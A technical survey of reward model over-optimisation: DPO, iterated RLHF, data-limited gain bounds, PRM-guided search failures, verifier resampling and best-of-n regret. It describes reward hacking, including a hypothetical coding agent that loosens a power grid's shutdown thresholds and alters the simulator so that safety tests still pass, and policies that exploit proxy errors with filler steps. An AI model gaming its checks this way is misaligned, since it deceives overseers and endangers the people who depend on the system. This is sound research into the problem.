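The likely cause is that the DPO loss does not fix how much probability goes to answers outside the data. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. If the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too, whether each has probability 0.5 or nearly all the probability has gone to C, which was never compared with anything. Real preference data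 cover a minute fraction of possible answers, so the probability of most answers is only loosely constrained. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference pair, the probability of both answers fell, and sequences outside the data gained a substantial share.

DPO's own statistics are little help in detecting over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

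### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If a proxy fails on answers unlike its training data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's answers, train a new proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose that the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy, and that α and β stay the same. Each round gains (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)), and the k rounds together gain

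d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

Retraining therefore adds β · d · log k. The α term is unchanged, so ordinary noise in the proxy is as harmful as before. The gain also grows slowly with the number of rounds: two add 0.69βd, three add 1.10βd and four add 1.39βd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed, though some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which fits the slow growth of log k.

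Other results differ from the prediction. Gao's formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, but Wolf and colleagues got their worst results that way. A policy that had over-optimised in an early round did not recover when it was trained against a better proxy, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The most reliable procedure restarted from the supervised model each round and trained the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Averaging the old and new reward models took less compute but did not work as well with the smaller proxies.

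This is an imperfect test of the formula, which assumes short rounds that each end before the damage is serious. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps per round with a very small KL penalty, long enough for the first policies to go well past their peak. In their best procedure, every round starts again from zero, so the distances do not add up. Its benefit seems to come from proxies that improve as comparisons accumulate, an effect that Gao's calculation excludes by holding α and β constant.

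## How preference data limits the gain from optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxy reward models, whatever their size, predicted preferences barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues propose such a formula, relating the number of comparisons used to train a reward model to how far a policy can usefully move from the reference policy and how much gold reward it can gain by moving.

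### A model of choosing among compared answers

The model starts with a large set of possible answers. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is admissible for a given prompt with probability p, so p roughly measures how useful comparisons made for one prompt are for another. Labellers compare M pairs of answers, and whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the rewards or the future prompt.

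The reference policy chooses an admissible answer without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy must not exceed a budget of K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain over μ satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so the gain is small if the policy is allowed to change very little or if there are only a few comparisons. The bound holds regardless of how the developer fits the reward model or whether the labels contain random errors.

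### Why the bound holds

The limit from K follows from the KL-regularised optimum. When β = 1 and the reward is some quantity f, the highest value that the objective can reach is log Z, where Z is the average of e^f under the reference policy. Every policy therefore satisfies

average of f − KL divergence ≤ log(average of e^f under the reference policy).

Let f be t · (R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy R is normally distributed, so the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t · gain − K ≤ t²σ²/2, or

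gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so we can choose the one that minimises the right-hand side, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K), a limit that no training algorithm can exceed. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved this limit for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

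The limit from M starts with a count. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The most the policy could gain is the amount Z by which the best admissible compared answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does. (This Z is unrelated to the one above.)

To bound the average of Z, note that e^(tZ) cannot exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all the admissible compared answers, because the largest term is part of the sum. There are at most 2pM such answers on average, and each contributes e^(t²σ²/2) on average, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Since e^(tx) curves upwards, t times the average of Z is at most the log of that average. This gives

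gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

which has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in the place of K. The best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This argument does not depend on the labels being pairwise rankings. The limit comes from the number of answers that labellers examined, so it would be the same if they recorded the exact gold reward of each one, and more careful labelling cannot raise it.

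The table gives the limit for σ = 1 and a K too large to matter.

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2M), in nats | Largest gain, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 4,800 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 38,400 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Using 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37% when p = 1. Each additional answer examined adds less, because the best of many normal draws is only slightly better than the best of a few. When only one answer in a hundred carries over to a new prompt, the same increase raises the limit by 84%, but from a lower starting point.

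### Setting the divergence budget

A limit is useful advice only if a policy can come near it. Aouad and colleagues show that one can, with a particular choice of pairs. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. The policy then looks at up to e^K of the admissible ones and returns the best. As K and the data grow, its gain approaches

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

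For a fixed p, this falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy labels, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they won gives the same result once the dataset is large enough.

They recommend that K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, while a larger one moves the policy further with no prospect of further gain and risks over-optimisation.

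The rule determines how fast the budget should grow, but not where it should start. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at 13.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 1.6 million draws. The policy that ranks √(2M) answers stops improving at 6.7 nats, or about 2,100 draws. Nobody knows p for a real dataset either. A developer who has found a good budget by experiment can still use the rule to update it, adding roughly 1.2 to 2.3 nats for a tenfold increase in comparisons.

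### The experiment

To test the formula, the team repeated Gao's design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family supplied the gold reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from a public collection of questions people had asked chatbots, about a third of them on coding. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 answers, which the team split into 300 separate pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons.

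They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The tests used best-of-n and tilting, which applies the formula for the KL-regularised optimum to each prompt's 8,192 answers. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n or β they tried.

They then fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M) to ten proxies at a time, using four candidates for f. The table gives R², the share of the variation each curve explains, for some of the tests. In the noisy tests, they sampled the gold model's preferences at random, with the probabilities given by the usual preference formula. This changed 33.6% of the labels.

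| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. With exact labels, the difference in fit between these two was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by only about 4% of the total rise. For a developer, either curve means that each tenfold increase in data adds about as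 much as the previous one, or slightly less.

The fits also leave the intercept *a* free, so they test the shape of the curve but not the prediction that 500 times the data gives 37% more. The team also did not fit the distance at which gold reward peaked. Best-of-8,192 is only about 8 nats from the reference policy, well short of the 13.3 nats in the table above, so the advice about K rests mainly on the theory.

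Taken literally, the model also predicts no gain on the test answers, because none of them appeared in any comparison and a policy in the model has no information about such answers. Even for the training answers, it would predict a gain that does not grow with M. Each of them appeared in one comparison, and the winner of a single comparison is on average 0.56σ better than a typical answer, however many other pairs there are. The measured gains must come from generalisation: the proxy learned features of good answers that carried over to new ones. The model represents this only through p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylised measure. The square-root-logarithmic curve describes the data well, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism behind the theorem.

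M also grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the effect of more comparisons is mixed with that of more varied prompts. Variety may matter a good deal. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds that, when dividing a sampling budget during optimisation, its error bound is smallest with one answer per prompt if every answer uses the same amount of the budget.

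Aouad and colleagues used a reward model instead of people, as in Gao's work. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

The bound flattens as K grows, but the gold reward in Gao's experiments fell. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof cannot be over-optimised because it scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average gold reward, so raising one raises the other. This equality is not guaranteed when the proxy is a trained network.

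Mroueh shows what kind of error would produce a fall. Suppose that the proxy overestimates the gold reward, and that the overestimate grows at least in proportion to the distance from the reference policy, at a rate δ. Then the gain in gold reward is at most

√(2σ² · KL) − δ · KL*,

where KL is the distance of the policy that is optimal for the proxy, and KL* is the distance of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward. If the two distances are about equal and d is their square root, the limit is d · (√2 · σ − δ · d). This is the shape of Gao's law for best-of-n, and because the limit itself turns down, the gold reward has to fall eventually. The derivation assumes the growing overestimate, though, and does not explain where it comes from.

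The gain also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold rewards for four of their test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. Good answers would then be closer to the average than the normal model assumes. Tails fatter than a normal distribution's have the opposite effect. For one common family of fatter-tailed distributions, Mroueh proves a higher limit, with an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the tails are heavy enough, a KL budget puts no limit on the proxy reward.

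### When a bad choice is worse than no choice

In Aouad's model, optimising a worthless proxy does no harm, because the policy picks an arbitrary answer, and arbitrary answers are on average as good as the reference policy's. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar selection problem in which optimising such a proxy can do harm. The agent chooses among outcomes in the world and has a consequentialist objective, which scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them.

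Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between the performance of two robots. The first is untrained and moves at random, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The second is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function, so it rearranges the world into whatever scores highly, and almost any such world is terrible for people.

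Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/a) · D.

Here a is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the second with a probability close to the average result of optimising a random reward function. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits.

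The factor 1/a arises because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, and circumstances make just one group attainable. The agent takes the highest-scoring outcome in that group. For the result to be safe most of the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, and each group takes information to get right. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. The label of a comparison carries at most one bit, so a reward model would need at least that many comparisons.

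In one example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresees this strategy can forbid it, but the argument is that nobody can list all such strategies in advance.

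The theorem is less worrying the further preferences generalise, because it assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about any other. A second version groups outcomes into clusters of equal value, and a becomes the chance that a whole cluster is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance is still tiny, but they assume that all outcomes in a cluster are attainable or unattainable together. If a broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running normally" were attainable nine times in ten, 1/a would be 1.1 and the bound would require about 4 bits.

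Their remaining theorem supports limited optimisation. However little information the designer provides, there is some proxy that, with KL-regularised optimisation at some strength, yields a better policy than the best uninformed one. The only condition is that some of the equally promising uninformed policies are in fact better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the proxy or the right strength, a problem Aouad's rule is meant to address in a milder setting. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that the agent keep learning people's preferences while it acts, but their theorems don't cover this case because they assume a fixed proxy.

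## When deeper search with a step-scoring model gives worse answers

The laws and limits for best-of-n apply to a method that uses its proxy once, to choose among finished answers. Tree search uses its proxy after every step, which gives it more opportunities to act on the proxy's errors. Mathematics is convenient for testing whether this makes tree search fail sooner than best-of-n, because an answer key shows when accuracy starts to fall. Most of these experiments use beam search guided by a process reward model (PRM).

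### Beam search at small and large budgets

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison using Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems. They first trained a PRM on the hand-labelled PRM800K dataset, but even best-of-n easily exploited the PRM's errors, probably because GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2 had written the labelled solutions. They then trained another PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions, labelling each step by how often PaLM 2 reached the right answer from there.

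In the main version of their beam search, the model writes N first steps, and the program keeps the best-scoring quarter. The model then writes four alternative next steps for each one kept, and the process repeats for up to 40 rounds. For both beam search and best-of-n, the program adds up the PRM scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. A third method generated up to three more steps before scoring each candidate. This should have made the scores more accurate, but the method generally did worst of the three for the same budget.

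The results also depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by PaLM 2's success rate. In the two easiest groups, a larger budget lowered beam search's accuracy but not that of best-of-n. Beam search consistently beat best-of-n in the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress in the hardest group. They explain that PaLM 2 often solves easy problems without help and the PRM already scores most of those solutions correctly, so further search mainly amplifies the PRM's remaining errors. On harder problems, the model rarely finds a right solution by itself, so guidance helps more. Choosing the method by difficulty roughly matched best-of-64 with only 16 solutions, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty.

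Beam search favoured some degenerate solutions. One correctly converted between three made-up units, then continued with blank steps and lines such as "And we're done!" The PRM scored many of these extra steps at about 0.9. Other solutions were only one or two steps long.

### More samples, fewer problems solved

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Some searches used a PRM and others a value model. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

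With one finished solution per problem, PRM-guided search scored over 20 points higher than repeated sampling on GSM8K's school math problems. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, sampling overtook the value-guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions favoured search, because it generated eight candidates for every step it kept and so produced far more text per solution.

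The table shows the percentage-point difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath. In the last two rows, the training data excluded problems of the level tested.

| MATH difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
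| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At large budgets, search fell furthest behind repeated sampling on hard problems, whereas Snell and colleagues found that it did harm on easy ones. This is probably because the two results use different measures. On an easy problem, 32 separate samples and 32 solutions from a search will both almost always include a right one, so coverage hardly differs. On a hard problem, each separate sample is another chance at a right solution, while the solutions from a beam search may all share a bad early step. Coverage is the right measure when a proof checker or answer key can pick out the right solution. It overstates the benefit of repeated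 sampling for a user who needs a single answer, because something still has to choose that answer.

Yu and colleagues also looked for where value-guided searches failed. They generated up to 16 completions of each partial solution to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77 to 89% of failed searches, the language model had written a workable partial solution, but the value model ranked it too low to be kept. The rest failed at a step where the language model had written nothing workable.

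### A stronger PRM, and best-of-n as the opponent

The PRMs in Yu's experiments learned from noisy public labels. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a stronger pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM released for it, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The researchers measured the accuracy of the answers each method returned.

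| Method | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-8, scored by the PRM at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 partial solutions kept | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at every step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at every step | 71.2% |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 solutions right | 79.8% |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated considerably more text for no gain. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, did very badly. Another method, designed for the study, samples next steps until the expected rise in PRM score is too small to justify another sample. Its best accuracy was 71.4%, so finding higher-scoring steps did not lead to more right answers.

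Accuracy this close to best-of-n is a milder failure than the falling accuracy in Snell's curves. This experiment also used small budgets, so it does not show what happens with hundreds of solutions.

The PRM was least reliable on partial solutions, where tree search relied on it most. The correlation between its score and whether the answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on most kinds of problem that the PRM had not been trained on. Best-of-8 and this version of MCTS used only the scores of complete solutions. Among the tree searches, this version of MCTS had the best average rank.

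### How pruning errors add up

Beam search cannot recover a partial solution it has discarded. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at each step the search keeps at least one good branch with probability 0.95. A good branch then survives to the end in 36% of runs (0.95²⁰). Raising the per-step probability to 0.99 increases this to 82%.

Even 36% may be a large improvement on a single sample. If the model on its own has a 0.9 probability of staying on a workable path at each step, one sample succeeds only 12% of the time. But separate samples fail independently, so at least one of four is correct 40% of the time, and at least one of eight is correct 65% of the time. This reproduces the crossover in Yu's experiments, although real steps are not independent and a model can recover from some mistakes. Keeping more branches gives a search limited protection, because a PRM is likely to misjudge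 similar branches in the same way.

Each comparison is also another chance to select a candidate whose score is mistakenly high. Best-of-8 compares eight scores once, while a beam search that considers 32 candidates at each of 20 steps compares 640 in total. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this for a PRM with random errors that are largest at early steps, and proves a lower bound on the chance that some hopeless candidate outscores every workable one. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one is workable, but also adds hopeless ones that may score well by chance. The second effect can outweigh the first when the model rarely writes a good step. Keeping four candidates in the beam makes failure less likely, but it still happens if four hopeless ones outscore all the workable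 ones.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the useful number of candidates. They assume that one candidate in n is right, that its true quality is Δ higher than the others', and that each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates gains about σ · √(2 log(n − 1)) from its error. This equals Δ when

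n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

The limit is below 3 candidates if Δ = σ, about 8 if Δ = 2σ, and about 91 if Δ = 3σ. Dalal and colleagues conclude that searching over more candidates than this should do harm.

Their model does not support that conclusion. The right candidate has the highest average score, so choosing the top scorer finds it more often than decoding without search, which chooses at random. The formula gives only the point at which the highest-scoring wrong candidate outscores the right one on average. Search does worse than no search only if the scorer's errors are systematic, for example if it scores fluent text highly whether or not the text is correct. Gao and colleagues drew the same distinction for best-of-n.

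Dalal's team found that the effect of beam search on accuracy depended on the scorer. They tested it on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, keeping up to four partial solutions and writing four continuations of each. When they scored with the model's own perplexity, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 54.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 42.4% to 38.5% for Mistral 7B, and did not change for Qwen2.5-7B. With a PRM, the same three models gained 6.2, 8.9 and 3.4 points. The standard errors were up to 3.7 points, so the declines are less certain than the gains. The baseline was a single sample, so the results don't show that PRM-guided search beats best-of-n. The team also lacked the resources to test wider beams and find where the gains end.

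### Resampling until a verifier accepts

One way to avoid pruning errors is to generate complete answers one at a time until a verifier accepts one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the accuracy this method can reach.

Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. In each draw, the chance of an accepted right answer is 0.10, and the chance of an accepted wrong one is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

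0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045) = 69%.

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but the 69% does not change. Only a better model or a stricter verifier can raise it.

When tasks vary in difficulty, later accepted answers are less likely to be right. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half the tasks and 2% of the time on the other half, with the same verifier. Among answers accepted on the first draw, 93% are right. Most easy tasks get an accepted answer early, leaving mainly hard ones, so the share falls to 52% for answers accepted on the third draw and 30% on the fifth. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after three draws, even ignoring the computation used.

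Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming. They used the ordinary tests of two benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were also more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

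This ceiling applies to a verifier that only accepts or rejects. A reward model gives graded scores, so best-of-n can in effect become stricter as n grows. That helps only as long as higher scores still correlate with better answers.

### Can better guides restore the gain?

Better PRMs make tree search more effective. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a PRM trained on both step labels and final results. In its tests, a small Qwen3 model kept four partial solutions and wrote 12 continuations of each. The model scored 4.9% higher on two mathematics tests when guided by this PRM than when guided by a value model trained only on final results. This result compares two scoring models in the same search, not tree search with best-of-n, and a better PRM can also improve best-of-n, as STAIR's did. In the experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, a perfect judge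 would have gained 7 points just by choosing correctly among the same eight solutions.

Other results strongly favour search. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model, given extra computation at inference, beat a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 competition problems. But the best way to use that computation depended on the model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem, which agrees with Snell's results.

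The most direct evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps comes from Joo and Klabjan. Their method leaves the PRM unchanged but chooses which partial solutions to keep by maximising

sum of PRM scores − B · √(sum of similarities over all pairs),

where the sum includes each solution's similarity of 1 with itself, and B is larger when the PRM is less reliable. For two nearly identical solutions the square root is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is about 1.41. With B = 1, the search therefore prefers the unrelated pair unless its total PRM score is at least 0.59 lower. The penalty equals the largest total error that the set could have if the PRM's errors vary smoothly, so that similar solutions get similar errors. The method improved PRM-guided search by 17 to 35% on average, and in 14 of 16 settings it also beat the other methods tested, including ones that scored only finished solutions.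 It would help less if the PRM overrated something that very different solutions have in common, such as a closing line of filler.

Yu's team tried a simpler precaution. Their program picks partial solutions at random, giving those with higher scores better odds. The chance that a selection step kept a workable solution rose by 2 to 12 percentage points, with the largest gains on problem levels missing from the training data. The team measured selection steps rather than the accuracy of a complete search.

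Other methods let a search return to earlier branches or avoid a reward model. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) describes a search that backtracks after each finished solution and deletes heavily explored openings, so that the next attempt follows a different plan. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a version of beam search that returns the most probable solution it finds and has a guarantee that does not depend on a reward model. The guarantee holds only if the right solution is the most probable one, and the perplexity experiments suggest that it often isn't.

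Searching over whole solutions removes the need to score unfinished ones. Wei and colleagues describe search trees of this kind, in which each branch is a rewrite of an earlier solution. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its answers and tested a simple chain of rewrites. A chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of separate samples. However, revision turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, so the program had to choose the final answer from the whole chain. Errors in scoring finished solutions still affect this kind of search, and the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found still applies when the verifier only accepts or rejects solutions.

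### From mathematics to preference rewards

The 36% survival figure doesn't apply directly to ordinary conversation. An early pruning error may do less harm there, because a weak opening sentence usually makes a reply only slightly worse, whereas one wrong step can ruin a proof. Snell's and Yu's crossover points are also specific to particular models and PRMs, most of which are small or old by now.

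Unfinished text is also difficult to judge in alignment, and may be harder to judge there than in mathematics. In both PPO-MCTS and TreeBoN, ordinary reward models were unreliable at judging partial replies. PRMs for mathematics can learn from answer keys, which is one reason their errors are easier to find. Even so, DeepSeek's team expected a policy trained against a PRM to exploit it.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) provides a closer test on open-ended tasks. A language model acting as judge received a written rubric and scored each partial reply from 0 to 100 for its potential. Beam search improved with larger budgets in every setting, up to 20 continuations per step with five kept. But for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, it did worse than a single direct answer, particularly at small budgets. Best-of-n with the same kind of judge improved consistently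 as the number of samples grew. The judge also had more guidance than a reward model normally has, since few users supply a rubric listing what a good answer should contain.

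## Best-of-n sampling against a flawed reward model, and a pessimistic alternative

Best-of-n scores only complete answers, so it avoids the mistakes that tree searches make on unfinished text. It still over-optimises when n is large enough, as Gao's curves showed. Some loss is unavoidable, since no method can reliably find the best answer using a score that is wrong about it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much of the loss is unavoidable and how much comes from how best-of-n selects an answer.

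### Regret, error and coverage

The analysis covers one prompt at a time. A method may sample answers from the reference policy and use their proxy rewards and probabilities, but it has no access to their true rewards. Three quantities describe how well it can perform.

Regret is a comparator's average true reward minus the method's, where the comparator is a better policy used as a target. If the comparator averages 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and best-of-n averages 0.7, the regret is 0.2.

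The error ε measures the quality of the reward model as the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's answers. If the reward model is exact on 99 answers out of 100 and wrong by 0.1 on the other, ε is √(0.01 × 0.1²) = 0.01.

The coverage coefficient C is the average, over the comparator's answers, of the comparator's probability divided by the reference probability. A large C means poor coverage. For example, if the comparator always returns the same answer, C is 2 when the reference policy gives that answer half the time and 100 when it gives it 1% of the time.

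Even when ε is small, the reward model can make large errors on rare answers. With ε = 0.01, it could overrate a bad answer by 0.7 if that answer appears only once in 5,000 draws.

C and ε together limit how far the reward model can mislead a method about the comparator. The average error over the comparator's answers equals the reference policy's average of (probability ratio × error). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

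√(C · ε²).

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much less regret than this. For any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the regret is at least a quarter of √(C · ε²), however many answers the method draws. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.1, which is the size of the error on the hundredth answer in the example above.

### The bound for best-of-n

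For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret of best-of-n is at most

C/n + √(n · ε²).

C/n is the loss from good answers that the draws miss. Best-of-n can't produce an answer as often as the comparator does if the comparator's probability for that answer is more than n times the reference model's. The ratio of these two probabilities averages C over the comparator's output, so such answers make up at most C/n of that output.

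The term √(n · ε²) is the loss from errors in the reward model. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n. The term then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The table shows this calculation for C = 2 and ε = 0.01. The last column shows how often a batch contains the overrated answer that appears once in 5,000 draws.

| n | Loss from missed answers | Loss from reward errors | Bound on regret | Batches with the overrated answer |
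| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.08% |
| 54 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.0004 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 63% |

The bound is lowest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 54 here. In practice a developer cannot calculate this number, because C and ε are unknown and differ between prompts.

Even with the ideal n, the bound of 0.11 is about eight times √(C · ε²), which is 0.014. This ratio grows as the reward model improves. Dividing ε by 8 divides √(C · ε²) by 8 but the best-of-n bound by only 4, because that bound is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that for every n there is a case in which the regret is roughly ε^(2/3) or more, so a cleverer analysis would not remove the gap. The gap arises because raising n finds more good answers but also gives the reward model's errors more influence.

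Best-of-n does much better if the probability ratio is not large for any answer. If the ratio never exceeds 2, for example, the loss from missed answers falls as e^(−n/2), and the bound drops to about 0.04 at n = 11.

Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition. Their natural comparator is the reference policy restricted to right answers. If the reference policy is right half the time, this restriction doubles the probability of every right answer, so the average and the largest ratio are both 2. When answer quality varies by degrees, the largest ratio can be exponentially greater than the average.

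### How InferenceTimePessimism works

Huang and colleagues propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that controls computation and caution separately. Pessimism is a principle from reinforcement learning: treat an option as worse when its estimated value is less certain. The method replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, and aims for the policy that maximises

average proxy reward − β × (chi-squared divergence from the reference policy).

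The chi-squared divergence here is half the reference policy's average of (p/p₀ − 1)², where p is an answer's new probability and p₀ its reference probability. This equals (C − 1)/2, with C now the coverage coefficient of the new policy. The penalty therefore acts directly on the quantity that determines how much damage reward errors can do. The exact solution is

p(y) = p₀(y) · max{(r(y) − λ)/β, 0},

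where the normalising constant λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the reward, instead of exponentially as with the KL penalty, and it is zero for any answer that scores below λ.

The program approximates this policy in four steps:

1. It draws n answers from the reference policy and scores them.
2. It finds the λ for which max{(r − λ)/β, 0} averages 1 over those answers, by sorting the scores and working upwards.
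3. It goes through a set of n answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, scaled so that an answer with the highest possible reward would always pass. It returns the first answer it accepts. This procedure is called rejection sampling.
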